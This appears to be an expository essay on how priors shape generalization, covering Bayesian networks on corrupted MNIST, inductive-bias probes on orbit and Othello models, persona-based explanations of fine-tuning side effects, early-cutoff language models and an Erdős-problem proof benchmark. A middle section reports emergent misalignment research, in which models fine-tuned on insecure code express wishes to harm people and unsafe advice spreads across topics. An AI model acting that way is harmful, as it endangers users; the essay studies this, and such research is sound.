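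In a linear model, averaging over the posterior would remove the problem from the mean prediction, because the random terms average to zero. After a ReLU, they no longer average to zero. For example, adding a random term with a standard deviation of 10 to a unit's input of 1 raises its average output from 1 to about 4.5. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a bright enough dead pixel makes each sampled network choose a class that doesn't depend on the digit.

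The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant in training. If two pixels always have equal values, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution, and it affects the prediction once noise makes the pixels unequal. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch, so the problem arises when such a relation holds across all the patches. Noise breaks these relations, while shifting the whole picture sideways mostly preserves them. This fits the results on MNIST, where Bayesian networks performed best on shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

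Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding noise along particular directions in the space of pictures. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training digits hurt the Bayesian network but not the ordinary one, while noise along the 50 directions of most variation affected both about equally. The explanation also implies that Bayesian networks should perform poorly after training on very small sets, which leave more directions undetermined. After training on 50 digits, the Bayesian network classified 53.4 per cent of clean test digits correctly and the ordinary network 66.4 per cent. After 1,000 digits, both classified about 90 per cent correctly.

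Ordinary networks stayed robust even without weight decay. Without it, gradient descent leaves the weights on dead pixels at their starting values, which are usually small. With larger starting values, the networks did worse on most corruptions. A network initialized with a draw from the prior would keep the same kind of random weights on dead pixels as an HMC sample has.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives a general version of the result for models that are linear in their weights. The posterior has the same covariance as the prior along any combination of weights that doesn't affect the outputs on the training inputs.

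Weights can keep their prior spread without doing harm, however. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that computes (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x. Perfect data determine only the sum in brackets. If that sum is 1 and M is 100, each weight keeps almost its full prior variance, and its covariance with its partner is only 0.01. The network is still right for every x, because the remaining freedom in the weights never changes its output. A dead-pixel weight, by contrast, leaves the output unchanged only on the training pictures. The paper recommends independent normal priors with equal variances, which suit this kind of redundancy but fail on dead pixels.

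### A prior based on the training pictures

The repair in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* is a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training pictures, the prior for the weights into a first-layer unit is

N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal direction in which the pictures have variance s², the weights have prior variance αs² + ε. For a dead pixel this is just ε. If ε were 0.0001, the 100 lit pixels would add a random term with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10. The prior uses the pictures but not their labels. Since the network only predicts labels from given pictures, this doesn't count the same evidence twice.

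With a convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7 to 96.5 per cent under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It hardly helped with fog or increased brightness, which raise the average pixel value and so shift a filter's output in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior that favours sums near zero greatly improved the results on fog and brightness, but not on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov helped with most corruptions, but the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one when the contrast changed.

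EmpCov also does not protect against misleading features that vary a lot in training. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. A fully connected Bayesian network scored 90.8 per cent with the standard prior and 87.0 per cent with EmpCov, which allows large weights on those pixels because they vary a lot.

Clean digits provide no evidence about whether to shrink the dead-pixel weights, because two priors that differ only in those weights give the training labels the same marginal likelihood, just as the original and mirrored calendars did for the carbon dioxide record. Choosing the smaller variance means assuming that features which never varied in training are irrelevant to the label. This assumption is sensible for stray light in a corner, but it would be wrong if a lit corner marked digits that had been turned upside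 down.

### Priors that change with the new picture

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. With two classes, their method multiplies the prior weight of each parameter setting by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that setting gives one of the classes for the new input. This factor is 0.25 for an undecided setting and about 0.01 for one that is 99 per cent sure, so confident settings lose weight before the label is known. Their example is a feature that is constant in training, so the data can't separate its coefficient from the constant term. When the feature takes a new value, the prior shifts to reflect the resulting uncertainty.

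They are right that a new input doesn't alter the posterior over weights in a standard Bayesian network, but wrong to conclude that it doesn't affect predictive uncertainty. *VIDS-Seg* (2026), which extends the method to outlining structures in ultrasound pictures of children's hearts, makes a similar claim. Uncertainty can grow under a fixed posterior, as it did with distance in the carbon dioxide forecasts, and lit dead pixels make sampled networks disagree. HMC's confidence on CIFAR-10 also separated familiar pictures from photographs of house numbers slightly better than an ensemble's did.

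Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates under distribution shift on synthetic and real data. Their method uses a second network to approximate the posterior for each new input, and trains it on small random subsamples of the training data that imitate possible shifts. Every subsample of MNIST would still have black corners, so the second network would itself have to extrapolate to a picture with lit corners. A prior that changes with the input can fail the earlier check on predictions made in different orders, because the predictions no longer need to come from a single prior over functions.

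### Does the failure count against the Bayesian account?

The results on corrupted pictures show that more exact inference does not always make a network more robust. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the gains of approximate Bayesian methods on such pictures may indicate that these methods approximate the posterior poorly. The results are also evidence against treating an ordinary trained network as a sample from this posterior, because the two can perform similarly on clean digits but very differently once noise reaches the edges.

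But the failure supports the narrower claim that the prior determines predictions wherever the data don't. The researchers traced the failure to particular weights, correctly predicted which kinds of noise would do harm, and improved the results by changing the prior on those weights. The evidence is weaker for corruptions such as fog, which required another prior designed for that problem.

To predict what a network will do with an image that has a lit corner, we need to know both the network's prior and how it was trained or sampled. HMC and ordinary training can share a prior and still give different predictions. When the training data don't determine a weight, HMC draws it from the whole prior, training with weight decay moves it to the prior's peak at zero, and training without weight decay leaves it at its starting value.

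## What pretrained models carry over to new problems

Researchers wrote the priors for Bayesian image classifiers as formulas, and the standard formula failed on pixels that had always been black in the training data. A LessWrong commenter expected networks to learn better priors in pretraining. On this view, fine-tuning, which is a little further training on a new task, updates the learned prior. A network that has learned how its training data arise should then need only a few examples of a related task to generalize from them correctly.

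### Reading a bias from what a model learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this idea with an "inductive bias probe", a method based on the no-free-lunch theorem. They fine-tune a pretrained model on many small data sets and compare the functions it returns to find out which functions it favours.

One test case is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each move in the data is a step left, a step right or a pause. "Right, right, left" and "right, pause, pause" both end at position 2. After pretraining a network to predict the next move, the researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled sequences, and record the labels it gives to other sequences. Then they start again with new random labels. If the network relies on the walker's position, it gives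 the two sequences above the same label every time, while sequences that end in different places often get different labels. The test doesn't score accuracy, because a position without a labelled example could have either label.

The researchers also used the board game Othello, where the data consist of the moves and the hidden state is the whole board. In each table cell, the first figure is for a network without pretraining and the second is for a pretrained one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

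| Design | Line: same position treated alike | Line: different positions told apart | Othello: same board treated alike | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

Pretraining improved the LSTM's prior for the line on both scores. On Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's prior for equal boards and made different boards harder to tell apart, even though about 90 per cent of the pretrained models' top-ranked moves were legal.

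A likely reason, Vafa and colleagues found, is that the models tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it drew still allowed the right moves. Later moves depend on the rest of the board, but the network can reread all the earlier moves at every step, so it doesn't need to keep track of the rest of the board to predict the next move. The designs that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player has more tiles.

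### Accurate orbits without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week or every six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million of these records. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) and was split into 7,000 bins, so the Earth would move about eight bins in a week. The transformer predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999 and could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

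In Newton's theory, an orbiting body's next position follows from the current positions, velocities and masses. Researchers fine-tuned a transformer on 100 small tasks whose outputs were linear functions of these quantities. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They then fine-tuned the pretrained model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on other solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to the model's predictions. It found a different force law for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did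 not contain the distance. A comparison learner given the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample.

That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because the comparison learner was given both masses in the formula, while the orbits contain almost no information about the planet's mass. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, which cancels when we divide the force by the mass to get the acceleration. The planet also pulls on the sun, but even Jupiter moves it by only about 0.005 AU, less than the width of a bin. But this doesn't explain why the distance was missing, since the positions show it directly.

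A model can predict orbits accurately and still fail in this way because there is more than one way to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A predictor that fits an ellipse to earlier positions and one that calculates the force give the same next position, so they fit the training data equally well. Similarly, no measurement up to 2003 could distinguish the original and mirrored calendars in the carbon dioxide example. The force task does distinguish the two orbit predictors. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that differ from one slice of the data to another.

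### Adding the missing preferences

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure came from a few design choices. The first is the use of bins for coordinates. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear prediction of a coordinate from the learned vectors had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network can't calculate a force that depends on them. In small trials on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins increased the unexplained variance in the coordinates about 2.5 times, and that making up for this took about 2.2 times as much data.

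Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and used the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up when the transformer continued an orbit from its own predictions, so they added noise to the positions it saw during training. With these two changes, the transformer fitted ellipses. They report that when they also limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces internally, as in Newton's theory.

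We can see why a short memory helps from the equation for a small time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

In the units of the simplified data, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration equal to minus its position. With Δt = 0.2, its next position is therefore about 1.96 times its current position, minus its previous position. A network that sees only two positions lacks the long arc that makes an ellipse easy to fit, so predicting the next position from the force is simpler. The sun's mass is constant in these data; if it varied, the network would need at least a third position to estimate it.

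This reply supports the Bayesian account, because changing the preferences changed what the network learned from orbits. It also counts against the commenter's further claim that built-in priors don't help much. The transformer did not learn Newton's law from twenty billion tokens of orbits (each token is one coordinate), but it apparently did when a few general assumptions about space and time were built in.

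### Old bird names

Language models are pretrained on much more varied data, and fine-tuning can change them in unintended ways. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning a language model on outdated bird names. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, says that the model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it could say that the United States has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

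The post explains this in Bayesian terms. Pretraining on text by many kinds of writers gives a model a distribution over characters, or personas. Each fine-tuning example raises the weight of the personas who would have written it and lowers the weight of the others. Suppose there are three personas, with weights chosen here for illustration.

| Persona | Prior | Probability of using each old name | Posterior after five old names |
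|---|---|---|---|
| Modern writer, modern names | 0.999 | 1/50 | 0.000003 |
| Nineteenth-century writer | 0.00099 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Modern writer who uses only old bird names | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.01 |

The bird names rule out the first persona, but no number of them can separate the other two. The ratio between those two stays at 99 to 1 because pretraining text contains far more nineteenth-century writers than modern writers who use antique bird names. The same reasoning favoured green over grue. On this reading, adding a few fine-tuning examples with up-to-date facts on other topics should remove most of the effect, because a nineteenth-century writer could not have written them.

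Damage from fine-tuning would not produce an answer that was correct in the 1880s. Another possible explanation is that old bird names and old facts share features inside the network, so strengthening one strengthens the other. This is harder to distinguish from the Bayesian explanation, because shared features may be how the network carries out something like a Bayesian update.

### Was the broad pattern already in the pretrained model?

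A related effect, emergent misalignment, provides more evidence. After fine-tuning on code with security flaws, a language model may express a wish to harm people when asked about other things. *The persona selection model* reports that training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly hostile if the user's request in each example explicitly asks for insecure code. A Bayesian learner should react this way, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code on request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. But a network that merely learned to link the behaviour to the request would give the same result.

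Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that they could use a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but none of the strong runs that fitted the training data equally well was clearly better aligned outside that data. Both results suggest that the pretrained model matters more than the optimiser's exact path.

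*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides a more direct test by changing the pretraining data in an artificial world of eight domains and twelve tasks. The researchers trained a model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it for eight steps to give a second kind on one task in one domain. They varied how much of the pretraining data contained the second kind. For an easy task, this share made little difference to how far the second kind of answer spread to other domains. For a hard task, the model seemed to need earlier exposure to it. The easy-task result counts somewhat against the idea that the prior depends on frequency in pretraining. But the smallest share was 32.5 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a pattern is rare, as nineteenth-century writing presumably is in modern training data.

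How a fine-tuned model behaves on new problems depends on the training method as well as the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that unsafe advice spread further from one topic to others when fine-tuning changed a network's early layers than when it changed the late layers. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered. An exact Bayesian learner has no layers to choose between, so the training method accounts for at least part of how far the unsafe advice spread.

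Earlier fine-tuning can also affect how widely a model applies what it learns later. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines training under a prefix, a piece of text placed before the question. What a model learned under one prefix spread more widely if an earlier round of fine-tuning had changed its default character. This is consistent with the model having a prior estimate of how similar characters are across contexts and revising it in the first round.

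The Bayesian reading would have stronger support if it helped people predict side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) gave machine learning researchers fine-tuning data and asked them to identify a behaviour that the data caused. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. A leading language model scored 86 per cent on the same 64 data sets. Some of these were chosen to be surprising, so the scores don't measure how predictable the effects of ordinary training data are. But the model's score shows that the effects follow regularities that people mostly miss when they ask what sort of writer would produce such text.

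Many of the effects that Ye and colleagues found in a model with 1.7 billion weights also appeared in larger models and in other model families. This suggests a common source, plausibly similar pretraining text. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which a model with some trait, such as a fondness for an animal, passed it on to another model through plain number sequences. No reader could infer such a fondness from a list of numbers. A Bayesian could answer that the relevant likelihoods are the model's own, and that the numbers may be slightly more probable for a writer with that fondness. But then the claim can't be used to make predictions until someone measures those likelihoods. Anthropic says in *Persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, that it is confident the account explains an important part of current assistants' behaviour but is less sure how complete the account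 is.

### Language models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Modern language models have read about almost everything we might ask them to discover. The transistor test that lsusr proposed in 2021 avoids this problem by training the model only on texts from 1930 or earlier. The model would not need new physics, because Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. The first working transistor came in 1947, but a proposal for a field-effect transistor also dates from 1926. This makes the test harder to interpret, because a model that had read the proposal could repeat the idea from memory.

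Several groups have since trained models on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a transformer with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, Talkie-1930, on 260 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for classical Chinese.

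Luo and colleagues compared some of these models with modern ones on three multiple-choice tests. Two consist of school science questions, and in the third the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which would be about 25 for guessing.

| Model | Latest text | Weights (billions) | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday scenes |
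|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

These scores measure general ability and don't settle whether a model with an early cutoff can derive later discoveries. But if it fails to, the cause may be weak general ability rather than a limit on extrapolation. A model that gets about a third of the harder school questions right is unlikely to design a semiconductor device. Qwen3-4B does much better than Talkie-1930 with fewer weights, so size is not the main obstacle. Models with early cutoffs have far less text to learn from, and some of the questions use modern terms that would be unfamiliar to them.

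A success would also be hard to trust, because later text can leak into the training data. This must have happened with Talkie-1930, which correctly names the American president of 1936. Another model, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes prints "Digitized by Google". To check for such leaks, Luo and colleagues gave models descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how probable the wording was under each model. The models trained on old text gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities stayed roughly level across the centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work on average, but an average would not reveal a few leaked pages about semiconductors.

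Modern knowledge can also enter when researchers teach a model to answer questions. To limit this, Luo and colleagues took their model's example answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of common function words. A user's question can still leak modern knowledge. For example, asking a model whose training data ends in 1930 for a small solid device in which one current controls another gives the model part of the invention.

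### Open mathematics problems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a computer can check a proof and a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, introduced a benchmark of this kind on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 that were still open in August for their interest and difficulty. He chose them from 652 open problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

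A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. Of the first five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, and it solved two. Epoch AI then gave it larger budgets and more attempts, and the total rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
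|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the remaining problems had between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and all of them failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000.

The record has since changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page the organisation updates by hand, listed 17 of the 68 as solved on 29 October. That count covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI earlier that month. None of the models Epoch AI has evaluated could have learned a solution in training, because their published knowledge cutoffs all predate the first solution.

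Epoch AI accepts a submission to its benchmark only if it passes Comparator, which checks that the proof establishes exactly the given statement from permitted axioms. Epoch AI also lists other people's solutions for context and links to OpenAI's papers and Lean proofs, but it doesn't report that each of them passed this check. Comparator can't check whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI took most of the statements from an existing public library. AI wrote the rest, and Bloom reviewed them.

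### Extrapolation, or recombination plus search?

A Lean proof is a chain of permitted steps from known axioms. A program that tried every chain, shortest first, would eventually find any proof that exists, so in one sense all proving is recombination plus search. But that program would take far too long, so a useful prover has to focus its search on the steps most likely to lead to a proof.

Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices with ten options each. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many for blind search. A prover that gives the right option a probability of 0.8 each time gets all 20 right in about 1.2 per cent of its attempts, so it needs about 87 attempts on average, with the proof checker Lean rejecting the failures. This is guess-and-check again, but the prior is over proofs instead of weights. The prover has extrapolated only if its prior remains accurate for choices unlike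 those in any proof it has learned from, because a proof in which every choice has a close precedent only combines familiar moves.

Known results played a large part in at least one earlier case. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. Applying an old theorem to a new problem is recombination, but mathematicians publish such work and value it highly. Epoch AI also encourages it in its own test by letting models consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

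Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model without the papers that contain the main idea of a proof, leaving those papers out of the offline collection as well, and checking whether the model still finds the idea. A cutoff date would exclude all later papers at once. A model trained only on mathematics from before 1950, with Lean to check its work, could attempt theorems proved later, and historians already know which ideas those theorems needed.

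We can also measure how much search a proof takes. The amount should multiply with each unfamiliar step if the prior becomes useless on such steps, but rise much more slowly if the prior carries over. Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which suggests that its guesses there were well directed, although each attempt can include hours of trial and error. Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. Unless we know the number of attempts and the computing used, we can't tell from a list of solved problems how good the prior was.

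How hard people had already tried to solve a problem also matters. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems notes that some of the first Erdős problems solved by AI had attracted little attention. A problem may stay open because nobody has spent a week combining the known methods. Bloom's selection makes this less likely for the 68, though his judgement of their difficulty is subjective.

None of this replaces the transistor test. A prover can try thousands of wrong ideas because Lean catches each mistake with little computation. A model trained only on physics texts up to 1930 has no such checker for a device nobody has built, so it would have to predict how electrons behave in materials and conditions that those texts do not describe.
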